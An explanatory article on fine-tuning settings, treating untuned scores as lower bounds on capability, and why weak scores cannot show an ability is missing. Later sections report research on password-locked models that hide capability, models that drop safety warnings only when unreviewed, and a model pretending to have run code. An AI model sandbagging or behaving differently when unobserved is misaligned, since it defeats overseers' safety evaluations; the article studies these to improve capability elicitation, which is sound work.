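# Untuned fine-tuning as a lower bound on model capability, and fair baselines in scaling comparisons

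## Fine-tuning, training settings and sweeps

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a fairly small set of examples from one task, to make the model better at that task. Researchers use it to adapt models to practical work and to measure them, since a fine-tuned score is one estimate of what a model can do. That estimate depends on a few settings, also called hyperparameters, that researchers choose before training starts. Badly chosen settings can make a good model score very poorly.

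A typical study fine-tunes five models of different sizes on one task. The researchers copy a learning rate (the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model) from an earlier paper, train each model once, and report one score per model. Near the end of the paper, they concede that they didn't search for better settings, so the scores are lower bounds, meaning that each model can do at least this well and perhaps better.

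The sentence treats two questions as one. The first is whether a score from untuned settings is a valid lower bound on the model's capability, meaning the best score the model can reach on the task within a stated set of prompts, training methods and budgets. The second is whether comparing five such bounds shows which model is better, or how ability grows with size. Both answers depend on how the settings affect a training run.

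### What fine-tuning changes

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers first set these weights by pretraining the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous general collection. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on the smaller task dataset. In both stages, a procedure called an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model assigns a low probability to the correct text.

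Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which is expensive for large models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, took GPT-3 as their example: it has 175 billion weights, and every fully fine-tuned copy takes up as much storage as the original, about 350 gigabytes. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

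If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, so B and A together hold far fewer numbers than W. For a square matrix 4,096 wide, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The constant α scales the correction. A starts random and B starts at zero, so BA is zero and training begins exactly at the pretrained model. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and corrected only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, which cut the storage needed per task to about 35 megabytes. The saving in computation is smaller. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, calculates in its article *LoRA Without Regret* that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning per pass.

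### The main settings

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) points out that every fine-tuning run requires the same decisions: learning rate, batch size, LoRA or full fine-tuning, number of passes over the data, optimiser, and data. LoRA also requires choosing the rank, the scale α and which matrices to adapt.

Batch size is the number of examples the optimiser averages over for each update. In a single pass over 100,000 examples, a batch of 16 gives 6,250 updates and a batch of 128 gives only 781. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model on mathematics and searched for a new learning rate at each batch size. Accuracy could still differ by over 10% depending on the batch size.

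An epoch is one pass over the whole dataset. More epochs give more updates, but on the same examples, which the model eventually starts to memorise. In tests by O'Neill and colleagues, this happened after about two epochs. Further training worsened the loss on held-back examples and did not improve the quality of the outputs. Rank limits how much the correction can store, and they found that raising the rank helped up to about 64 but did little after that.

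### Why the learning rate can be too small or too large

At each step the optimiser computes the gradient g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights θ the opposite way. The learning rate η scales the move:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · g(θₜ)

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, work through the simplest case, a parabolic loss with curvature a. At a distance e from the bottom, the gradient is a·e, so one step with learning rate η changes the distance to (1 − ηa)·e, where a negative value means the step has crossed to the other side. When ηa is tiny, each step barely reduces the distance. When ηa equals 1, a single step reaches the bottom. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots but ends closer than it began. Above 2, each step lands farther away on the opposite side, and the error grows without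 limit. The learning rate therefore has a ceiling of 2/a, which falls as the curvature increases.

A real loss surface curves differently in different directions, but the same learning rate applies to all of them. Cohen and colleagues give an example with curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other, so the learning rate must be below 0.1 for training to converge. At 0.09, training converges, and after 49 steps the error in the shallow direction is about 1% of its starting size. At 0.11, the error in the steep direction grows by a fifth per step and is more than 7,000 times its starting size after 49 steps. At 0.009, training is stable, but 64% of the shallow error remains after 49 steps. A fine-tuning run has a fixed number of steps, so a rate that is too small leaves the model undertrained.

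In language models, the sharpest curvature of the loss is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for several versions of LoRA that start from different values of A and B. One version, PiSSA, started with about ten times the curvature of ordinary LoRA, and its best learning rate was ten times lower. Two others started with up to a hundred times the curvature of ordinary LoRA, but their best learning rate was only about 18 times lower. Higher curvature therefore predicts that the best learning rate will be lower more reliably than it predicts how much lower.

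The parabola is only a guide. When Cohen and colleagues trained real networks past the ceiling, the loss fluctuated but did not diverge. It kept falling over longer stretches, while the curvature settled close to 2/η. They used plain gradient descent on fairly small networks. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, note that there is no definitive proof that large language models, which use more elaborate optimisers, follow the same pattern.

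The measured scores have the expected shape. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Google's small Gemma-3-1B model with LoRA on 100,000 mathematics examples and tested it on two mathematics benchmarks. The table shows some of their results as percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000011 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.00011 | 18.4 | 15.7 | 13.7 |
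| 0.0002 | 20.0 | 17.5 | 15.9 |
| 0.00063 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.0011 | 11.7 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| 0.002 | 1.5 | 13.3 | 17.0 |
| 0.0063 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Read down any column and the score climbs slowly, peaks, and then falls off a cliff. Read across the peaks and they nearly agree, at 20.0, 20.5 and 20.3. But the peaks sit at different rates. A researcher who took 0.0011 from a paper that used batches of 128, and ran it with batches of 16, would report 11.7% for a model that reaches 20%. (Batch size matters less here than in Lee and Lee's experiments, perhaps because the range is narrower; Lee and colleagues also saw the peak itself drop once batches became very large.)

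Copying a learning rate from one training method to another is even riskier. Thinking Machines Lab swept learning rates on 14 models and found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues put the ratio closer to 33.

A high learning rate can also damage abilities that the score on the new task does not measure. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model's other abilities depend on, and the collapse of those earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained a seven-billion-weight model to call software tools under various settings. Two configurations finished 1.03 percentage points apart on the new task and 9.27 points apart on a set of older abilities; the one with the lower learning rate and smaller batch kept more. To test whether high-rate models forget more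 simply because they have trained further, Rofin and colleagues compared runs at the same fine-tuning loss in four models of about a billion weights each. The runs with higher rates still scored lower on general tasks.

### Validation data, test data and seeds

Researchers cannot calculate the best settings in advance, so they try several and keep those that score highest. Every score depends partly on luck, and the highest is likely to be one of the luckier ones, so it tends to overstate the model's performance. The standard precaution is to split the examples into three sets. Researchers train the model on the training data, choose settings by the score on the validation data, and report the score on the test data, which they use for neither training nor choosing settings.

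*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) found that choosing configurations by test score instead of validation score raised reported accuracy by between about 0.1 and 2.8 points. The study trained 36,000 small models, running 30 searches of 30 random configurations for each of 40 pairings of a model type with a benchmark. It picked a winner from each search twice, once by each score. The order of the models hardly changed when every model was chosen by test score. When only one model in a comparison was chosen that way, it moved up at least one place in 18 of the 40 cases.

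Some evaluation sets are too small to split into one part for selection and another for reporting results. The tool-calling task that Joshi and colleagues used has only 97 evaluation examples, so, as they acknowledged, they used the same examples for both.

Scores also vary by chance with the seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator and so determines things like the initial values of A and the order of the examples. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds end with different scores. For ordinary LoRA in the experiment above, the standard deviation across three runs was under one point in nearly every cell. The exception was the score of 17.0 at the edge of the cliff, where the standard deviation was 2.7. When settings are poor, a single run can therefore be an unreliable measure even of those settings.

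### Sweeps and what they cost

A sweep trains the same model several times with different settings and keeps the run that does best on validation data. The simplest form is a grid search, which tries every combination from a short list of values. Learning rates on the list usually rise by a constant factor, because the plausible range spans several powers of ten. O'Neill and colleagues planned 1,008 runs on such a grid, combining different learning rates and batch sizes for nine models and four datasets. In 38 of them the model ended up no better than before fine-tuning, and all 38 used the highest learning rate. A grid also needs to extend past the best value on both sides, because if the best value tested is at the end of the list, a better one may lie outside it.

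The number of runs in a full grid search is the product of the number of values for each setting. Lee and colleagues considered up to 16 learning rates, six batch sizes and seven ranks. Trying every combination would have taken 672 runs for one model, one method and one task, before any repeats, so they varied batch size and rank only in selected cases. Random search limits the number of runs by trying a fixed number of randomly drawn combinations, but it can miss good settings. In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), 30 random trials took about half an hour, and the settings they found scored three points below those from a grid search that tuned the settings in order of importance. Bayesian search uses earlier results to choose what to try next, but it still takes many runs. *LPDS* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, reports more than 75 for each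 training set.

For the study with five models, trying six learning rates with three seeds each would take 5 × 6 × 3 = 90 runs instead of 5, and trying three batch sizes as well would take 270. A common way to reduce the number of runs is to sweep with one seed and repeat only each model's best setting with the other two, which would take 30 runs plus 10. *ltzGLUE* (2026), a benchmark for Luxembourgish, did this to compare its models more fairly. It used up to 30 runs for each pairing of model and task, for a total of 1,440 runs plus 96 repeats, or 59 days of computing. The paper still warns against treating the winning values as optimal, because the search ranges were narrow.

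Researchers often skip tuning, and demands like these explain most of those cases. Lee and colleagues checked 64 LoRA papers and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. *RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (2025), an entry in a competition on evaluating AI tutors, cites hardware and time as reasons for not tuning. The team preferred to try many kinds of model, and acknowledges that this may have limited the performance of any single one.

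Cost can also lead a single study to tune some models more than others. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT models at the company's default settings because fine-tuning them cost too much, but used a grid of 216 runs for two Llama 2 models. The grid varied rank, batch size, epochs, numerical precision and model size, but not the learning rate.

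## When a fine-tuned score is a lower bound on capability

A study that skips the hyperparameter sweep can still make a valid claim about each model individually. Suppose a model answers 62% of 500 test questions correctly after one fine-tuning run, with a learning rate that wasn't tuned for it, and the researchers conclude that it can do at least this well. Whether they are right depends on what "can do" means and on assumptions that have little to do with tuning.

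### Capability as a maximum

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a set of possible inputs, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score on the task is the expected score of its output on a random input. For school mathematics problems with right or wrong answers, this is the probability that the program solves a new problem. The 62% is an estimate of this probability from 500 questions.

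The definition carries over to a model under a particular setup. A setup s is everything that affects the answers: the prompt, any tools, the training data and method, the settings and the seed. Write μ(s) for the model's expected score under setup s, and S for the set of setups that the researchers allow. Capability is the highest expected score in the set:

C(S) = max μ(s), over all s in S

Researchers need to state S, the set of allowed setups, because capability depends on it. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, counts everything from careful prompts to external tools as elicitation. A model with a calculator may well do better at arithmetic than the same model without one. Adding setups to S can't lower the maximum score, so a lower bound for one set also holds for any larger set that contains it, but it may not hold for a smaller one.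 For instance, a fine-tuned score is not a lower bound on what the model can score through prompting alone.

Treating the seed as part of the setup is a choice, and it means a lucky run counts. This seems fair, since the trained model exists and anyone who has it can use it. If S contained only recipes, each scored by its average over seeds, one lucky run could beat its recipe's average, so researchers would need several seeds to establish a bound.

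### The argument

The case for calling the score a lower bound has three premises:

1. The setup that the researchers used belongs to S.
2. The reported score estimates the expected score on new items, within a known margin.
3. The metric measures the ability that the claim names.

A maximum is at least as large as every member of its set, so C(S) ≥ μ(s), and capability is at least the reported score minus the margin. Vergara-Browne and colleagues apply the same logic to a minimum. They measure a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. No algorithm can compute that length in general, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper bound on it.

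None of the premises requires good settings. A badly chosen learning rate is still one of the choices in S, and the model still earned its score with it. Poor tuning only widens the tuning gap, C(S) − μ(s). The researcher who copied a learning rate and got 11.7% from a model that reaches 20% could truthfully have reported "at least about 11.7%". Even a run that scored 1.1% would give a true lower bound, though a useless one. (For loss the direction reverses: an under-tuned run shows that the lowest reachable loss is at most the observed one.)

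S usually includes prompting the model without any training, so the untrained score is also a lower bound, and sometimes a tighter one than the fine-tuned score. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 196 parameters of a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.2% to 43.7%, but its score on one of them, MATH500, fell from 63.6% to 62.0%, so the untrained score is the tighter bound there.

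### Sampling error

A model that gets 310 of 500 questions right, or 62%, may have been lucky in which questions it got. If the questions are independent draws from the task, the standard error of a proportion p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 2.17 percentage points. A lower bound is wrong only if it is too high, so it needs only a one-sided margin. For 95% confidence, that margin is 1.645 standard errors, or 3.6 points. The score therefore supports a claim that the model's accuracy on the task is at least about 58.4%.

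The margin shrinks slowly, since halving it takes four times as many questions. The same 62% would support a lower bound of 60.2% on 2,000 questions, but only about 54% on 97, the size of the tool-calling set that Joshi and colleagues used. Very small tests give weak lower bounds. AIME 2024, one of the benchmarks in Morris and colleagues' study, has 30 problems. Solving five of them gives a score of 16.7%, but an exact binomial calculation supports a lower bound of only about 7%.

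Questions that share material lower the bound further. If the 500 questions came in groups of ten about the same passage, and the model always got a whole group right or wrong, the test would contain only 50 independent results, and the bound would fall to about 51%. Real groups are less uniform, but the simple formula still sets the bound too high.

### Choosing a run by its test score

One advantage of an untuned study is that researchers who fix the settings in advance and train once can't pick a lucky result, whereas a sweep lets them do so. Suppose 20 runs are equally good, but their measured scores vary by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so it is too high by about 2.8 points. With five runs the inflation would be 1.7 points, and with 100 runs it would be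 3.8.

That calculation assumes that the runs differ only by luck. In a real sweep, some settings are better than others, and part of the best run's lead comes from its settings. The inflation can therefore be much smaller, as it was in some of Fregonara and colleagues' searches.

Choosing a run by its validation score and reporting its test score removes the problem. If the validation data favour a mediocre run, the bound is looser but still valid. Researchers with no data to spare for validation can widen the margin instead. To be 95% confident in all 20 bounds at once, they allow each a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%, which means subtracting 2.81 standard errors from each score. If the best of the 20 runs scored 62% on 500 questions, the bound would be 55.9% instead of 58.4%. This correction works however closely the runs' scores are correlated.

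How much this inflation matters depends on the size of the claimed gain. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each number of trained parameters, averaged each over three seeds, and took the best. If they chose the learning rate and reported the score on the same questions, and single runs had a standard deviation of one point, taking the best would inflate the score by about 0.8 points on average, compared with the 15-point gain that is their main result.

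Researchers who do no tuning can still select among results without noticing. They may keep the checkpoint with the best test score, try several prompts or rules for extracting the answer, or repeat a run because its score looked suspiciously low. Each adds candidates that the margin has to allow for.

### Contamination and shortcuts

Contamination means that the model has already trained on test questions or close copies of them. The score then mixes remembered answers with solved problems. If a share c of the questions leaked and the model gets all of those right, its accuracy a on new questions follows from

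observed score = c + (1 − c) · a

If the observed score is 62% and a tenth of the questions have leaked, accuracy on new questions is 57.8%. This 4.2-point error is slightly larger than the sampling margin, and a larger test does not reduce it if the same share of its questions has leaked.

By training a single parameter, Morris and colleagues raised a Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by roughly five points, to about 82%. Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models at every scale, and the researchers suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, the training may partly have brought out memorized solutions. That would support the view that the model already contained something useful, but weaken the claim that it can solve new problems.

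A shortcut is a pattern that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test is supposed to measure. For example, if the correct option on a multiple-choice reading test is usually the longest, a model fine-tuned on examples from the same source can learn to pick long options and score well without reading the passage. Fine-tuning is especially vulnerable to shortcuts because the training examples usually come from the same source as the test and contain the same patterns. The score is still a valid lower bound on the model's ability to answer questions of that kind, but a lower bound on reading comprehension requires a test without the pattern.

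Guessing has a similar effect. On questions with four options, a model that knows 49% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 62%. So a score of 58.4% is a lower bound on what the model can score on this test, but not on the share of answers it knows.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A harder objection is that the score measures a different model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and if the training examples taught the task, the original model may never have had the ability. On this view, the score shows what the model can do after fine-tuning, which is less informative than what it could do before.

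The definition of capability formally answers the objection, because S includes training and so any ability the model can learn within S counts. But if S allowed unlimited training, researchers could erase the weights and pretrain again from scratch, and all models with the same architecture would have the same capability at everything. The bound is therefore informative only when S limits the data and computation for training. Even then, it describes what the model can learn to do within those limits, which is different from what it can already do.

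Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability that a model already has, while teaching a new one takes more information. A developer assessing whether a model is safe to release would want to know whether training brought out an ability or taught it. Accuracy before and after training isn't enough to tell, because a model may start at 10% either because it lacks the ability or because it answers in the wrong format, and reach 62% in both cases.

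One approach is to limit how much the training could add. In an earlier paper, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, trained small numbers of randomly chosen parameters. They compared the result with full fine-tuning by the share of the performance gap that the small run recovered:

share recovered = (small run − before training) / (full fine-tuning − before training)

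If a model scores 40% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, a small run that reaches 60% recovers half of the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Across model families, sizes and types of task, a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered.

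A hundred parameters at 16 bits each take up 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. Very little of a complex skill would fit there, so most of what produces the improvement must already have been in the frozen weights. This is strong evidence for elicitation, but "up to half" describes the best cases, and the rest of the gap may need more teaching. The share recovered also depends on how well the researchers tuned the full run. If better settings would have raised the full run's score from 80% to 90%, the small run in the example recovered 40% of the gap instead of half.

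### Excess description length

The number of trained parameters limits how much information training can store in a model. Donoway and colleagues' 2026 paper proposes a measure of how much it actually stored, counting only information that helps on new examples. The measure uses the loss in bits, which is −log₂ p when the model gives the correct label a probability p. A probability of one in eight gives a loss of 3 bits, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero.

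During the first pass over the data, the researchers record the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, and add these losses up. Then they subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the final model:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here EDL is the excess description length, ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on held-out examples. The sum is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the inputs and the same starting model and trains it on each label as it arrives. The subtraction removes the part that remains unpredictable after training.

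Suppose a learner starts with eight possible rules for a task and assigns them equal probability. Each rule predicts a different label for the first example. The correct label has a probability of one in eight, so encoding it takes 3 bits. This label also identifies the correct rule, and the learner predicts everything correctly from then on. The final test loss is therefore zero, and the excess description length is 3 bits. One example is enough to eliminate the learner's errors because it already had the rules and the example only had to select one.

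Now suppose that each example's label is chosen at random from the eight. Encoding a label takes 3 bits before training, and encoding a new example's label still takes 3 bits afterwards because there is nothing to learn. With four examples, the measure is 12 − 12 = 0, even if the model has memorised all four.

Donoway and colleagues treat teaching differently, as a task made up of many separate facts. Each example shows one fact at random, and the model can know a fact only after seeing it. The table compares the eight-rule task with a task of 100 such facts, each of which saves one bit once the model knows it. The values are bits of excess description length per training example.

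| Training examples | Choosing one of eight known rules | Learning 100 separate facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 180 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Donoway and colleagues propose that changes in the value per example are signs of whether fine-tuning is eliciting or teaching. In elicitation, the model already knows the rule, so further examples add nothing and the value falls from the start. In teaching, the model has to learn the facts. The value rises at first, because a model that knows few of the facts still does badly on most new examples, and falls once the model has seen most of the facts.

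They report that the shapes appear in real models from the Llama and Qwen families. In one experiment, they manipulated the cause directly by teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand. This turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning, and finds that a few bits in a single example can sometimes unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

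The measure does not show how a model improved. Donoway and colleagues note that better predictions can come from understanding, pattern matching or memorisation, so a shortcut in the data would count as learned information. Learning the answer format also produces early gains, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

Poor tuning can distort the measure too. A low learning rate slows the model's improvement during the first pass, which raises the sum. If the learner with eight rules settled on the right one more slowly, with losses of 3, 2, 1 and 0 bits on its first four examples, and still ended with a test loss of zero, its excess description length would be 6 bits instead of 3. An untuned run can therefore make elicitation look more like teaching. A large improvement with a small excess description length is still good evidence of elicitation, but a large excess description length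 may only reflect bad settings.

The line between bringing out what a model knows and teaching it something new is also less sharp for knowledge than for rules. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned models to match medical terms with their identifiers. The models became more accurate on pairs they had already half known, and the better they had known a pair, the sooner they learned it. A single run on such data can bring out some facts and teach others.

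### What small training setups add

Restricting the training usually lowers the score, which makes the bound weaker. It also limits how much the training can teach the model, so the score is better evidence that the ability was already there. Morris and colleagues' results show both effects. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76% to 91% when they trained 13 parameters, and to 95% with 120. The 13-parameter run gives the weaker bound, but its entire update takes up only 26 bytes. The next table gives the model's average over six mathematics benchmarks, which was 40.3% before training.

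| Trained parameters | Size at 16 bits each | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 26 bytes | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 53.2% | 87% |
| 100,352 | 201 kilobytes | 54.6% | 96% |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 15 gigabytes | 55.2% | 100% |

The training method also matters. These runs used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times (four in the GSM8K runs) and training favours the attempts that reach the right answer. If every attempt fails, they all receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore depends on the model already solving some problems, which is another reason to read the gain as elicitation. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, with the same 13 parameters, reached only 83%.

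The size of the gain is less certain than the size of the update. The paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in the GSM8K experiment but 88.2% in its table of benchmarks, where the figure comes from another group's study. A different prompt or way of marking answers could explain the difference, in which case much of the 15-point gain may have been available without training. The scores for full fine-tuning also come from the other study, so the shares in the table compare runs that different people tuned.

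A tiny update can also limit overfitting in a way that researchers can prove. Thirteen parameters at 16 bits can take at most 2²⁰⁸ combinations of values, and the correction for picking the best of 20 runs extends to picking from all of these. With b bits and n training problems, accuracy on new problems is, with 95% confidence, no further below training accuracy than

√((b · ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

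For 208 bits and GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, the bound is about 10 percentage points. For a LoRA update with three million parameters, it would be thousands of percentage points, which guarantees nothing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of tiny update for this reason, with more refined bounds. The guarantee assumes that the starting model has not already seen the problems, so it does not protect against contamination in pretraining.

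To check whether restricted training separates what a model already has from what it must learn, researchers need models for which they know the answer. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five such models. Each showed one unwanted behaviour, such as leaving out safety warnings, only when its instructions implied that nobody would review the answers, while five control models never did. Ten methods of prompting for the behaviour failed to distinguish the two groups. Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on open examples of the behaviour, updating only 5% of the parameters, and the models that already had it picked it up more strongly than their controls.

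In a larger Qwen model, the paper compares a behaviour that an earlier search had found, pretending to have run code, with two that it had not: angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters produced 64% as much pretending as training all of them, and none of the other two behaviours. A model can already produce these behaviours but usually doesn't, so the results apply to abilities only by analogy. The number of parameters trained also has to fall in the right range. Training all of them closed the gap between models with and without the behaviour, and training too few taught it to neither. At 5%, even the model with a hidden habit of leaving tasks unfinished struggled to relearn it. The paper gives no error rates for the method.

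A similar contrast appears across model sizes. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 restored much of the reasoning performance of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, although their validation loss improved. The training material was the same, so the larger model probably had more of the ability before fine-tuning.

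However, fine-tuning that sounds small may still be large enough to teach a model new material. The same study also improved 32-billion-parameter models with a rank-1 LoRA, which trains 0.03% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. That is still about ten million parameters, or 19 megabytes at 16 bits each, which could hold a lot of new material. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) recovered 73–90% of the performance of full fine-tuning by training the same fraction of parameters, but its "sample-efficient" training set contained about ten million tokens, the word fragments that models process. A small absolute amount of information is stronger evidence of elicitation than a small percentage of parameters or a small number of examples.

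### The claim that a successful run supports

Most untuned studies use ordinary LoRA or full fine-tuning, which can teach a model new abilities, so a good score is evidence of what the model can reach with training. Showing that the model already had the ability takes separate evidence, such as a tiny update, a low excess description length, or a model with a known hidden ability, like the password-locked models of Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024). The score also supports a claim about that one model only, because lower bounds for two models don't show which is more capable.

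The model answered 310 of 500 independent questions correctly, with settings fixed in advance and no sign of leaked answers or shortcuts, so the researchers can write: "With 95% confidence, this model can reach at least 58.4% accuracy on new questions from this task when fine-tuned on this dataset within this budget. We did not search for better settings, so its capability may be much higher."

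## Why a poor fine-tuned score does not show that an ability is missing

If the model had scored 12% on those 500 questions instead of 62%, the same argument would show that it can reach at least about 9.6%. A 12% score gives very little support to the claim that the model can't do the task, which is what researchers who see such a score usually want to say.

One good setup is enough to establish a lower bound on capability. To establish an upper bound U, researchers would have to show that the expected score μ(s) is at most U for every setup s in S, including prompts, learning rates and training sets that nobody tried. An upper bound therefore always rests on an argument that the search would have found a better setup if one existed.

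Safety assessments often need an upper bound on capability. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing their models partly by citing upper limits on risk, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a staff member of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can't establish such limits because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out a model's best performance. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in a security benchmark. Another team then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt.

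Newer models show gaps of this kind too. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better once the test software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9%, at lower cost, with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Neither case involved fine-tuning, but an untried training setting can hide ability in the same way as an untried test setting.

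### How much a failed search proves

A failed search is still some evidence that the ability is missing. Its strength depends on d, the chance that the search would have succeeded if the model had the ability. If p is the probability that the researchers gave to the model having the ability before they searched, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a failure:

P(has the ability | search failed) = (1 − d)p / ((1 − d)p + 1 − p)

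Suppose the probability that a model has an ability starts at 50%. A failed search lowers it to about 5% if the search finds such abilities 95% of the time, but only to 41% if it finds them 30% of the time. One fine-tuning run with a copied learning rate could easily be the weaker kind of search. Its low score alone can't show that the ability is missing, because a run that missed the ability can produce the same score.

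To estimate d, researchers need models that certainly have an ability but don't show it. They know of few natural examples, so in 2024 one group built some.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained capable models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Anyone testing without the password would see only the weak score, but the researchers also knew the score with the password, which served as a ceiling. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and measured how close the models came to that ceiling.

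They used models with about seven billion weights and four main tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The datasets ranged from 3,726 faulty programs to 15,439 multiple-choice questions. For most tasks, the models imitated Pythia-1B, which is small enough to be bad at all of them. The researchers used separate problems for locking, fine-tuning and testing, and ran each experiment with three seeds.

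When the answer was a long text, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. The demonstrations didn't have to cover the whole task, since training on one branch of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, restored performance on the others as well as training on a mixture did. Results like these made fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations a standard tool. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still calls it the most widely adopted approach.

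The success depended on the number of training epochs. Greenblatt and colleagues found that many epochs worked best, whereas O'Neill and colleagues saw models start to memorise after about two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. With one demonstration, two epochs are only two updates. A researcher who used the usual number of epochs would probably have left the model locked and concluded that it couldn't do the task.

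### Where fine-tuning fell short

Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest this is because each example teaches less and is easier to memorise. The answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits of information, while a worked solution shows the model how to behave over hundreds of tokens. Fine-tuning on 20 multiple-choice examples could therefore miss an ability that one worked solution would have revealed on another task.

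On code critiques, the score rose quickly but stopped well below the ceiling. The models had learned to write strong critiques partly through training that rewarded good answers, and those critiques were better than any they learned to write by imitating the reference critiques. When the demonstrations came instead from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate, fine-tuning reached nearly the full score on every task. So the shortfall came from the demonstrations. Anyone who didn't know the ceiling would have missed it, because the curve levelled off just as it would if the model had reached its limit.

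Weak demonstrations had a similar effect. After training on answers from Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their ceiling, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. When a model is more capable than the one that produced its demonstrations, its learning curve can be flat because the demonstrations are weak.

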